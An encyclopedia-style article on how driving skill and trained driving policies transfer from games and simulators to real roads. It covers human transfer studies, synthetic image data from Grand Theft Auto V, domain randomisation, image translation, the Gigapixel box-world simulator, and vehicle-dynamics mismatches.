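# Transfer from simulated and game environments to real-world driving

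## What it means for driving skill to transfer

Transfer of learning is the effect that practice at one task has on performance at another. For driving, the practice takes place in a video game, a training simulator or a computer model of a city, and the performance takes place in a car on a road. Both people and software learn this way. People play racing games or sit in simulators before or alongside driving a car. Companies and universities train driving software in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and then install it in vehicles. The trained program, which engineers call a policy, turns what a driving system observes into steering and speed commands.

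Developers of automated driving software could hardly do without simulation. Showing with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026). A change to the software can require new evidence. Simulation also lets testers repeat the same dangerous situation a thousand times without endangering anyone.

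In *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for US Air Force researchers, Payne (1982) defines transfer as any effect of earlier training on a later task. Transfer is positive if the training helps and negative if it interferes. For example, a driver who switches from a manual car to an automatic and tries to press the missing clutch pedal shows negative transfer. One hour in a simulator can produce both kinds, by teaching a learner to check the mirrors but also giving them a false sense of how hard to brake.

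### The parts of the driving task

Suppose a ball rolls out between two parked cars. The driver has to see it (perceiving), expect a child behind it (anticipating), choose to brake rather than swerve (deciding), and press the pedal hard enough while holding the car straight (controlling). Researchers who study human drivers pay close attention to anticipation, and they use the term "hazard anticipation" for looking for and preparing for dangers that are not yet visible. Many automated systems divide the task similarly, with separate modules for perception, planning and control, while "end-to-end" systems replace some or all of these with a single neural network.

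The division is convenient but a little artificial. Ziv (2023) argues in *An embodied and ecological approach to skill acquisition in racecar driving* that perceiving and acting form one coupled skill, and that researchers should study the driver and car together. A racing driver sees a bend in terms of the speed at which the car can take it, and that speed falls as the tyres wear. If Ziv is right, practice in a vehicle that responds wrongly may distort what a driver sees in the road as well as how they use the controls.

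Games and simulators exercise these parts unevenly. A console racing game requires quick decisions and some anticipation of opponents' moves, but the player usually steers with a thumb, sees a narrow, flat picture and can restart after a crash. A wheel and pedals make the controls more like those of a real car. According to Ziv, a good racing simulator can model tyre temperature and wear, brake temperature, weather and the car's weight, and can send forces back through the steering wheel. It cannot reproduce the high g-forces or physical strain of a race.

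A training simulator for learner drivers typically has car-like controls, ordinary streets and staged hazards. It is best suited to practising anticipation and decision-making under normal traffic rules. Learners can also practise controlling the car, but the realism of that practice is limited by how accurately the simulator models brakes and steering, and most of the physical sensation of movement is missing.

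CARLA is a software simulator for training and testing policies without a human driver. Lambertenghi and colleagues found it in 45 of their 235 studies, more than any other simulator. It can exercise all four parts, but researchers often skip the first, perceiving. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) put a CARLA-trained policy in a full-size van. They describe policies that receive an exact overhead map of the scene instead of a camera image. Their version of the map is a grid of 192 by 192 cells, with 14 layers for features such as road surface, lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. Such a map is privileged information, meaning exact facts that a simulator can supply but a real car lacks. Training on it exercises deciding and controlling, but hardly exercises perceiving.

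### Near transfer, far transfer and identical elements

Psychologists distinguish near transfer from far transfer by how closely the two domains are related. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as occurring between closely related domains, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer as occurring between loosely related ones, such as algebra and Chinese. Using what one learned by reversing a simulated car into a bay to do the same in a real car is near transfer, while becoming more attentive in general from playing a racing game would be far transfer.

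Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth gave the oldest experimental account of why the distance between the practised task and the new one matters. In 1901 they had people estimate the areas of paper shapes. The participants practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after every guess, and improved a great deal. Nearly all of them improved less on other shapes of similar size than on shapes like those they had practised. Improvement was uneven even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42.

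Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where the two tasks have "identical elements", meaning particular ideas or habits that both tasks use. The exception among their participants fits the theory, because this person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it whatever the shape. On this view, a learner driver acquires a specific habit, such as looking over the shoulder before changing lanes, rather than a general power of "good observation". The habit carries over if the real lane change triggers it in the same way.

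Modern evidence also points against far transfer. Gobet and Sala report an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses of training with memory tasks, video games, music, chess and exercise games, covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 participants. Training produced near transfer, but far transfer was about zero when the comparison groups also did some activity, so that expecting to improve could not explain a gain. For adults who played action video games, the estimate was −0.01 standard deviations.

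*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) argues that a single average effect size for far transfer is misguided because it mixes unlike cases. It sets out nine dimensions along which two tasks can differ, and argues that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions. For driving, this view conflicts less with Gobet and Sala's than it seems to, because they pooled cognitive and academic outcomes, not driving. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a game improves general cognitive ability, but it provides little evidence about whether a game with a realistic wheel can teach someone to catch a skid. A simulator may also closely match real driving in one respect (the same decision at the same junction) and differ greatly from it in another (no fear, no sideways force).

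### How a policy learns

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning they collect N examples, each pairing an observation oᵢ, such as camera images and the car's speed, with the action or path yᵢ that an expert chose at that moment. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)),

where L measures how far the policy's output lies from the expert's. The expert may be a person or a program that drives well in a simulator because it has privileged information.

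This method's weakness is that experts seldom make the mistakes a beginner needs to learn to recover from. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that small errors then accumulate. A car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour with its heading off by one degree drifts sideways at about 35 centimetres a second. If it has 85 centimetres to spare, it reaches the lane line in roughly two and a half seconds. By then the camera shows a view that is rare or absent in the expert's data, so the next command is likely to be worse than the last.

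In reinforcement learning, the policy drives by trial and error and receives a numerical reward rₜ at each step, positive for progress and negative for a collision, for example. It is trained to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where γ is a number below 1 that makes early rewards count more than late ones. The policy learns from the consequences of its own errors, and it can find manoeuvres that no expert demonstrated. It also has to crash to learn, which is a strong reason to train it in a simulator. But the reward is hard to specify. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed rules can detect a collision but often miss whether the car yielded at the right moment.

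Many developers now combine the methods. They first train the policy by imitation, then refine it either with rewards or by letting it drive while a stronger "teacher" program supplies the correct action for the situations it gets into.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Tests of a driving policy differ in whether they let its errors accumulate. An open-loop test compares the policy's outputs with recorded human driving, without acting on them. If the policy steers left, the next frame still comes from the human's car, which went straight. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next.

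Some tests are in between. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes one in which the tested car moves freely and receives freshly simulated images, while all the other vehicles repeat paths recorded from real traffic. Those vehicles therefore move realistically, but they do not react if the tested car cuts in front of them.

Open-loop scores are quick and repeatable to compute, so it matters whether they predict closed-loop scores. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for policies with both scores. The traditional open-loop measure is distance from the path the human took. Smaller distances are better, so a useful measure would have a rank correlation near −1 with the closed-loop driving score. Across seven policies the correlation was −0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relation. The policy that stayed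 closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. Part of the reason, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that distance measures penalise valid alternatives. For example, a driver who waits behind a cyclist and one who overtakes safely end up in different places, but both may be driving well.

A newer open-loop score predicts closed-loop results much better. It drops to zero if the planned path causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise averages progress, time to a possible collision, and comfort. Over eight policies, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop score. One very cautious policy ranked third on the open-loop score but fifth in the closed-loop test, which they attribute to its penalties for driving too slowly. Eight policies is a small sample. The closed-loop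 test also ran in the CARLA simulator, so the result shows that a score on recorded data can predict a score in a simulator, but not whether either predicts driving on a road.

### Three gaps between simulator and road

A policy that does well in simulation usually does worse on a real vehicle. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap, and it has several causes that need different remedies.

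The observation gap arises because real sensor data differs from simulated data. For example, low sun on a wet road can obscure lane markings that are clear in a simulator. Huang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a policy trained on a complete overhead map must rely on a single forward camera with a noisy, partly blocked view.

The dynamics gap arises because a real vehicle and a simulated one respond differently to the same command. In the simple steering model that Huang and colleagues use, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles must turn its front wheels 7.7 degrees to follow a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A van with 3.7 metres between its axles must turn them 10.5 degrees. If a policy trained on the car turns the van's wheels by the same 7.7 degrees, the van will run wide, following a curve with a radius of about 27 metres. Delays in the steering and brakes and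 differences in tyre grip add to the mismatch.

The behaviour gap is the part of the sim-to-real gap caused by real road users acting differently from simulated ones. A policy trained among simulated drivers who routinely let a waiting car out of a side street will pull out at the wrong moment in a town where drivers close up to prevent it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists local traffic culture and rare events among the differences that simulated traffic only partly reflects. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead use "behavior gap" for differences in what the automated system itself does, which is closer to the whole sim-to-real gap.

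The gaps also compound. Huang and colleagues note that a policy gives unreliable commands when its observations are unfamiliar, and that an unfamiliar vehicle then distorts those commands further. Adding up separate measurements of each gap may therefore understate their combined effect.

### Measuring transfer

For human learners, the standard measures come from flight simulators. Let Yc be the real practice that learners need to reach a set standard without simulator training, Yx the real practice they need with it, and X the time they spent in the simulator. Then

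percent transfer = 100 × (Yc − Yx) / Yc

transfer effectiveness ratio = (Yc − Yx) / X.

Suppose learners normally need 20 hours on the road, but only 15 after 10 hours in a simulator. Percent transfer is the share of road hours saved, which is 5/20, or 25 percent. The ratio of road hours saved to simulator hours is 5/10, or 0.5, so each simulator hour saved half an hour on the road. If it had taken 50 simulator hours to save those 5 road hours, percent transfer would still be 25 percent, but the ratio would be 0.1. If simulator training instead raised the road hours needed to 22, both figures would be negative.

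The ratio depends heavily on how much simulator time people get. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) gave student pilots 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer and recorded the flight hours they needed to pass their final check.

| Trainer hours | Average flight hours to pass | Percent transfer | Ratio over all trainer hours | Flight hours saved per additional trainer hour |
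|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more flying time than they took. The last four together saved about 40 minutes. Povenmire and Roscoe calculated that, at the prices of the time, the trainer stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hour. The averages cover only the 46 of 65 students who passed. When the researchers used a less constrained measure of proficiency, the savings were similar but no longer statistically reliable. Diminishing returns are still plausible, so a transfer ratio is hard to interpret without the number of trainer hours it is based on. Payne's guide advises researchers to design studies that come as close as possible to the maximum transfer, so a ratio from a careful experiment may be higher than an ordinary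 driving school would get.

Policies need a different measure because many researchers aim for zero-shot transfer, meaning use in a new setting without further training there. The natural choice is the success rate on real drives divided by the success rate on matching simulated ones. A policy that completes 90 percent of its simulated drives and 63 percent of its real ones scores 0.7. This ratio measures retained performance, while the formulas for humans measure saved practice, so the two cannot go on one scale. The ratio also needs the raw rates beside it, because a policy that succeeds half the time in both settings still scores 1.0.

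### Grades of evidence

Studies of transfer test their learners in very different places, and the word "real" covers several of them. Five grades are worth keeping apart.

1. Another simulator. The learner moves to a simulator with different graphics, physics or traffic. This can expose a policy that has merely memorised its training world, but no part of the test is real.
2. Recorded real scenes. The images or traffic come from actual roads. They test the observation gap well, but no real vehicle responds to the learner's commands.
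3. A closed course. A real vehicle moves under real physics, usually with staged obstacles and few or no strangers.
4. The public road. All three gaps are present together, though a short drive in good weather will contain few dangerous moments.
5. Crash records. These count the outcome that matters most. Crashes are rare, however, so such studies need very large numbers of drivers or kilometres, and drivers who chose simulator training may have been more careful to begin with.

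A later place on the list does not make a study better designed. A large, well-controlled closed-course trial can be more informative than a few supervised trips through town. Some set-ups fall between the grades, such as a real car driving on an empty track while its sensors receive simulated images. Model cars are also hard to place. Their sensors and motors are physical, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues caution that success at that scale does not by itself establish transfer to full-size vehicles. Of the 235 studies in their mapping, 76 used a full-size vehicle in some part of the work, and 91 reported no physical equipment.

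## From rendered images to real cameras

A policy that steers well on rendered images can fail on images from a real camera. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to follow simulated country lanes, then ran it unchanged in a real car on a 250-metre private lane. The safety driver had to take over about every 9 metres, whereas holding the wheel straight would have required a takeover every 23 metres.

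A network trained on rendered images learns to rely on whatever pixel patterns best predict the right answer, including patterns that real streets lack. A simulated road usually has one of a few surface textures, so its edge is a clean change of colour, whereas mud and overhanging grass blur the edge of a real lane. A simple renderer leaves out the sun's glare and reflections on wet tarmac. A real camera adds grain, motion blur and sudden changes of exposure. Real streets also contain clutter that nobody thought to model, such as skips, scaffolding and advertising posters with people on them.

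Simulation isn't the only reason detectors trained on rendered images do badly on real ones. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) point out in *Driving in the Matrix* that detectors trained on one set of real photographs also do badly on another set taken in a different place with a different camera. So for a developer with no labelled photographs of the streets where the car will drive, the fair comparison is between training on synthetic images and training on real photographs from somewhere else.

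### Images from Grand Theft Auto V

One remedy is to render more realistic images. In the mid-2010s, researchers could take images from the commercial game Grand Theft Auto V, whose city was far more detailed than any they could build themselves. But the game did not provide the per-pixel labels needed to train a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian.

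*Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) got around this by placing software between the game and the graphics card. For each surface, the game sends the card a mesh that gives its shape, a texture, and a small program that computes how it reflects light. A given combination of the three almost always belongs to one type of object, so an annotator could click on a patch of pavement once and the software would label the same pavement in every other frame. The team labelled 24,966 frames in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds each. Hand-labelling takes about 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a set of real street scenes, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger one.

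They tested the result on CamVid, which has 367 training images. The usual score, intersection over union, divides the number of pixels the network labelled correctly for each class by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigned to that class, then averages over the classes. Training on the real images alone gave 65.0 percent, training on almost 25,000 game images alone gave 43.6, and training on both gave 68.9. The game images and only a third of the real ones gave 65.2, slightly more than the full real set alone. The game images had in effect replaced about 245 photographs, which would have taken about 245 hours to label by hand.

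Johnson-Roberson and colleagues labelled game images automatically. They read object positions, depth and object class from the game's memory and computed a tight box around each car. They then trained copies of the same car detector on either game images or real images from Cityscapes, and tested them on 7,481 photographs from KITTI, a dataset that none of the detectors had trained on. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70 percent.

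| Training images | Number | Easy cars | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Game | 50,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Game | 200,000 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 2,975 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

A detector trained on 10,000 game images did worse than one trained on 2,975 Cityscapes photographs, but one trained on 50,000 did better, so it took somewhere between 3 and 17 game images to match one photograph. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of lighting, colour and texture in the game. Increasing the number of game images from 50,000 to 200,000 added little. The comparison also somewhat favours the game, because its boxes fitted closely while those for Cityscapes came from that dataset's coarse outlines, and a detector that learned from loose boxes is more likely to miss the required 70 percent overlap.

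Neither experiment involved driving. Both tested perception on recorded real scenes, the second of the five grades of evidence.

According to *RealDriveSim* (2025), the game and Synthia, a purpose-built synthetic dataset of the same age, were still the most common sources of synthetic data for automated driving. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists several newer segmentation methods evaluated with the game's images. But a commercial game is a closed product, so researchers cannot easily add a sensor to it. *RealDriveSim*, one purpose-built replacement, supplies labelled laser scans along with its images. Recent work on complete driving policies mostly uses either scenes reconstructed from real recordings or worlds with almost no visual detail.

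### Randomising the images

Domain randomisation gives up on realism. The simulator draws the same scene many times with random colours, textures and lights, and the correct action stays the same each time. In symbols, if s is the scene, ξ the random appearance and a(s) the expert's action, training minimises the average of

L(a(s), π(render(s, ξ)))

over many scenes and many values of ξ. A policy that relies on the colour of the tarmac will often be wrong, because the colour keeps changing. The shape of the road is still informative, so the training favours it. The hope, as Bewley and colleagues describe the method, is that the random variation is wide enough to cover what a real camera records.

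Randomising appearance does not add objects that the simulator lacks, and it can destroy information the driver needs. A policy trained on traffic lights painted in random colours, for example, learns to ignore their colour. Developers therefore have to decide which visual features are irrelevant, which requires already knowing a good deal about the road.

### Translating between simulated and real images

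Bewley and colleagues instead trained a network to translate images from their cartoon-like simulator into real-looking ones and back, keeping the simulator's weather and lighting fixed. They had about 60,000 simulated frames labeled with the correct steering, and about 58,000 real frames with no steering labels and no matching simulated frames.

The system has an encoder E for each of the two kinds of image, which compresses a picture into a shared code, and a decoder G for each kind, which turns the code back into a picture. A simulated image x can thus become a real-looking image and return. Training penalises the difference between x and

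G_sim(E_real(G_real(E_sim(x)))),

so the code has to preserve the content of the scene on the round trip. A second network tries to distinguish translated images from genuine ones, which pushes the translations to look right. A third part, the controller, predicts the steering from the shared code. It learns only from simulated frames, but because real images produce the same kind of code, it can also steer from those.

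On the private lane this policy drove 3 kilometres without an intervention. Simpler uses of image translation failed. A controller trained in simulation and given real images converted to simulated ones went 10 metres between interventions. A controller trained on simulated images converted to look real went 28 metres, or about nine interventions a lap. Training the translator and controller together seems to have helped the translator keep the information needed for steering. In tests on recorded images, the error grew by about half when the controller could no longer influence the translator.

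Choosing a policy by those recorded-image tests would have meant choosing the wrong one. When error was averaged evenly over gentle and sharp steering, the policy that drove 28 metres had about half the error of the one that drove 3 kilometres.

The lane was private and empty, and the car drove at 10 kilometres an hour. The team also drove on minor public streets in Cambridge when these were free of other traffic, but reported no intervention rate for them. They observed that the car could usually drive there if, and only if, the translation succeeded. When the network translated a parked car into a piece of footpath, the safety driver had to step in. This failure is worrying because the translated image looks plausible, so nothing in the controller's input indicates an error.

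### Giving the policy an abstract view

A developer can also split the system into two networks. The first turns the camera image into a segmented map, in which all road is one colour and all cars another, and the second learns to drive from these maps instead of raw images. A simulator can produce the maps without error, and a map of a simulated street looks much like a map of a real one, so differences in texture and lighting between simulated and real images have little effect on the second network.

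The differences between rendered and real images still affect the first network. If it mistakes a wet patch for a kerb, the driving network receives a map that shows a kerb, with no indication of an error. A driving network trained on perfect maps has not learned to handle such mistakes. Abstraction therefore moves the observation gap to the first network, where engineers can work on reducing it with ordinary labelled photographs. The overhead map that Huang and colleagues' van computed from its camera is an example of this kind of abstraction.

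### How much synthetic data helps

Developers can add simulated data to real data instead of replacing it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, used Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many soft coloured blobs fitted to real recordings, so that a computer can draw the street from viewpoints the camera never had. They moved the recorded car up to 2 metres sideways or 20 metres along its path, drew what its cameras would have shown, and had a program with privileged information supply a good path from there. This produced examples of recovery situations, which human recordings lack.

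Tian and colleagues tested on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its score, out of 100, is similar to the newer open-loop score that Wang and colleagues compared with closed-loop results, but adds lane keeping and a few other measures. The hard version combines 244 real scenes with 4,164 rendered ones in which the car starts out of position. Tian and colleagues kept about 100,000 real scenes fixed and added up to 237,000 synthetic ones. The score rose from 24.4 to 30.2 for a planner that outputs a single path, and from 27.5 to 32.6 for one that uses diffusion to generate several candidates.

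The single-path planner stopped improving, and began to get worse, at about one synthetic scene per real one, while the other kept improving over the whole range. Tian and colleagues attribute this to scenes having more than one correct answer. If one synthetic example passes a parked van on the left and another passes it on the right, a planner that can give only one answer is pulled toward the middle, where the van is. So the point at which synthetic data stops helping depends on the planner as well as the data.

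It also depends on which scenes one adds. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, drew on the same synthetic pool but selected from it. They sorted scenes into 64 groups, tested the planner, fetched synthetic scenes resembling those it had failed, retrained it and repeated the process for five rounds. With 85,000 real scenes, their results on the hard benchmark were:

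| Synthetic scenes added | Single-path planner | Diffusion planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| 50,000 selected | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| 100,000 selected | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| 237,000 unselected | 30.2 | 32.6 |

The first 50,000 selected scenes improved the diffusion planner's score by 4.9 points, and the next 50,000 added only 1.1. Ruan and colleagues write that adding all available synthetic data often degrades performance. In their table, however, adding the data without selection was wasteful but still gave better results than using real data alone.

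I would read the size of these gains with some care, a reader might say, and there is a specific reason to do so.

Most scenes in the hard benchmark are rendered with Gaussian splatting, so a planner trained on such images may score better partly because the training and test images share a rendering style. On the ordinary version of the benchmark, which contains only real images, training on the same 237,000 scenes raised the two planners' scores by 2.9 and 1.7 points, from 81.5 and 84.2. Careful selection brought almost no further benefit there.

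Realism still matters a little. When Tian and colleagues compared equal numbers of well and poorly reconstructed scenes, the well reconstructed ones gave higher scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Adding synthetic scenes helped about as much with 100,000 real scenes as with 10,000.

### Gigapixel: learning to drive among boxes

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator with deliberately unrealistic images. Vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles are plain blue boxes, lane markings are thin strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Because there is so little to draw, one graphics processor can simulate 50,000 agent steps per second, where an agent step is one vehicle receiving its images and moving once. The simpler of Gigapixel's two renderers is about a thousand times faster than the Gaussian-splatting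 simulator HUGSIM.

Training has three stages. The first produces a teacher, a small network that receives exact positions instead of images. It trains for 25 billion steps by reinforcement learning in self-play, with copies of the network acting as each other's traffic. The street layouts and starting positions come from 335,000 recorded scenes.

The second stage trains a student that receives pictures of the box world from four cameras. Reinforcement learning directly from pictures would be far too slow, so the student learns by imitating the teacher in situations that the student's own driving produces. This addresses the drift common in ordinary imitation. In each situation, the software copies the simulation, lets the teacher drive the copy for four seconds, and uses the resulting path as the correct answer. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about one three-thousandth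 as many steps as reinforcement learning from pictures to reach the same level of driving. The full student trained for 150 million steps.

Only the third stage involves real cameras. Rowe and colleagues took 85,000 to 103,000 recorded frames and redrew each one as a box scene, which gave them pairs of pictures of the same moment. They froze the part of the student that plans and retrained only the part that processes images, minimising

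L_plan + λ‖E_real − E_box‖².

The first term compares the path planned from the photograph with the path planned from the boxes. The second compares the internal features E computed from the two pictures. Training therefore pushes the photograph's features to match those of the boxes, and the planner does not need to be trained on photographs. This stage does not use human driving paths as training targets, but it does need recordings in which someone has already labeled the position of every vehicle. The image network was also pretrained beforehand.

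The table compares the resulting policies with versions of the same networks that learned from human driving. HUGSIM scores combine safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. The last two columns show separate results for the real scenes and the rendered, out-of-position scenes in the hard NAVSIM-v2 test.

| Policy | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 | Real scenes | Out-of-position scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
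| One path, human data | 20.7 | 25.5 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| One path, Gigapixel | 33.2 | 29.5 | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| 64 candidate paths, human data | 35.7 | 48.3 | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| 64 candidate paths, human and SimScale data | 38.1 | 54.7 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| 64 candidate paths, Gigapixel | 38.5 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 63.5 |

The headline scores are 38.5 on HUGSIM, the best in the comparison by 0.4 points, and 50.1 on NAVSIM-v2, where several other methods do better. The last two columns are more informative. Both Gigapixel policies did worse than their human-trained counterparts on undisturbed real scenes, but better when the car started out of position. Driving among boxes seems to have taught them to recover from bad starting positions while making them somewhat worse at ordinary driving.

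The single-path policies give the cleaner comparison because the 64-path version uses a separate component to pick the best candidate. Rowe and colleagues trained that component on recorded real scenes to predict a driving score closely related to those in the benchmarks. Without the adaptation method's feature-matching term, the single-path policy's HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

In HUGSIM's "Extreme" scenes, where other vehicles behave most aggressively, the 64-path Gigapixel policy scored 21.6, against 32.5 for the human-trained policy. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained policy tended to drive fast and so outran vehicles that were trying to hit it, while the Gigapixel policy yielded and got stuck. Across all scenes, the Gigapixel policy's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, and the human-trained policy's at 5.27. This is a reasonable defence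 of the Extreme result, but aggressive traffic cannot explain why the Gigapixel policy also scored lower in the easy scenes, at 67.4 against 73.3.

Both benchmarks are built from recordings, and neither has a policy drive a physical car. HUGSIM runs a closed-loop test inside a reconstruction of a recorded street. NAVSIM-v2 checks a planned path without supplying new images along the way. The best policy in HUGSIM completed only about half of its route on average.

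### Which visual skills carry over

Road layout and the geometry of nearby objects transfer best. Bewley's policy learned to follow a lane in a cartoon-like simulation, and Gigapixel's learned to steer around vehicles shown as featureless boxes. In both cases, knowing how to respond to a bend or a stopped car carried over from simulation, but recognising one in a camera image had to be learned largely from real images, and the developers needed tens of thousands of them.

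The effect of simulated data on rare objects is less predictable. Richter and colleagues also tested their game images on KITTI, with only 100 real training images. Adding the game images raised the score for pedestrians from 1.0 to 29.7 percent, because the network had learned almost nothing about them from the real images. The score for cyclists fell from 27.9 to 22.6, and for signs from 43.2 to 40.5. The smaller changes may be noise, since there were only 46 test images. Still, a simulator can clearly help with an object that is rare in the real data if the simulator includes a good version of it. Rowe and colleagues list the lack of debris, unusual obstacles, weather and changes of light among Gigapixel's limitations.

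Distant cars are harder to detect. In the car-detection experiment, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 200,000 game images improved detection only for smaller or partly hidden cars, not for easy ones. Even with the larger set, the score for hard cars was 0.42. The detector trained on real photographs showed a similar drop, so this weakness is not specific to synthetic data.

Traffic signals are small, and their meaning depends on colour. Gigapixel's student uses images 434 pixels wide. If a camera covers 60 degrees, a signal 30 centimetres across is about two pixels wide at 50 metres. Training on a bright sphere in an empty simulated world is also poor preparation for finding a small red lamp among brake lights and shop signs. The evidence on signals is mixed. In the out-of-position scenes, the single-path Gigapixel policy complied with traffic lights 96.8 percent of the time, compared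 with 98.7 percent for its human-trained counterpart, while the 64-path version did slightly better than its own counterpart.

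## From simulated vehicle response to a real vehicle

A policy can interpret its camera images correctly and still put the car in the wrong place because the real vehicle responds differently from the simulated one. Part of this dynamics gap is geometric, and engineers can measure it directly. The rest changes with the weather, the cargo and the age of the tyres.

The geometric part follows from the bicycle model, the steering model behind the earlier example of a van running wide. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that both roll exactly where they point. Let L be the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, and let κ be the curvature of the path, which is 1 divided by its radius. The front wheels then need an angle of

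δ = arctan(L × κ).

A turn with a radius of 10 metres has a curvature of 0.1 per metre, so a car with a wheelbase L of 2.9 metres must turn its wheels by arctan(0.29), or 16.2 degrees. If a van with L = 3.75 metres turns its wheels by the same angle, it follows a radius of 3.75 / 0.29, or about 12.9 metres. By the end of a right-angled turn, the van is nearly 3 metres too far out, which is most of a lane's width.

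A mismatch in steering units can do more harm than the longer wheelbase. Vehicles differ in their steering ratio, which is how far the steering wheel turns for each degree the road wheels turn, and in the largest angle the road wheels can reach. Many policies output steering as a fraction of that largest angle. According to Huang and colleagues, the default car in CARLA can turn its front wheels 70 degrees, while their Ford E-Transit van can turn its front wheels only 38.5 degrees. The 16.2 degrees in the example is 23 percent of the simulated car's maximum. On a van with the Ford's limit and a 3.75-metre wheelbase, 23 percent turns the wheels 8.9 degrees and gives a turning radius of about 24 metres.

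Delay matters more as speed rises. If the wheels respond a tenth of a second late, a vehicle travels 42 centimetres in that time at 15 kilometres an hour and 2.8 metres at 100. The delay also varies, because perception, planning and control share one onboard computer. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that whether a fast car stays stable often depends on the worst delays, so the average delay is of little use to engineers.

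The bicycle model holds only while the tyres have enough grip. Following a radius R at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R. On the 10-metre turn, that is 1.7 metres per second squared at 15 kilometres an hour, far below the roughly 8 that tyres can supply on dry tarmac. At 35 kilometres an hour it is 9.5, more than the tyres can supply, so the car slides wide whatever its steering angle. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, point out that a tyre's sideways behaviour also varies with its temperature, pressure and load, and consider it infeasible to model all of these effects accurately.

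### Fitting a model and randomising the rest

The obvious remedy is to make the simulated vehicle more like the real one. *Race to Recovery* (2026), which develops safety systems from learned racing, separates what engineers can measure from what they must infer. They can measure the mass, the wheelbase, the outer dimensions, the split of torque between the axles and the steering limits. For the tyres, the chassis and the lag in steering and speed, they look for the parameters θ that minimise

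Σ k‖x_sim(θ) − x_real‖²,

where x is the vehicle's motion and the weights k set how much each comparison counts. In other words, they adjust the unknown parameters until the simulated vehicle moves as the real one did.

A fitted model describes the vehicle on the day it was measured, but the battery then runs down and the tyres wear. Developers therefore also randomise the simulated physics, much as they randomise images, so that the policy has to cope with a range of vehicles.

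*Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (Chisari, Liniger and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of how to choose the range. The researchers trained a policy on 50 hours of simulated driving, then used it to race a 1:43-scale model car on an 18-metre track with walls. The simulator multiplied each predicted acceleration by 1 + ε, where ε was random. To set the range of ε, they drove the real car with a conventional controller, measured the errors in the simulator's step-by-step predictions, and chose a range that covered about 80 percent of them. For forward acceleration, ε ran from −1.5 to 1.5, so a command could produce anything from two and a half times the predicted acceleration to half of it in the opposite direction.

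Without this randomisation, the real car could not complete a lap. But when the range covered all the recorded errors, the policy became too cautious. A policy trained on a family of vehicles has to brake early enough for those with the worst grip, so it brakes earlier than necessary on the others. Duckietown's *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving* describes the same trade-off in small robots. Randomisation cut the gap between simulation and reality by 90 percent, but one setting produced an overly conservative policy. That project also varied the lighting, lane markings and behaviour of other robots, so the improvement cannot be attributed to randomised physics alone.

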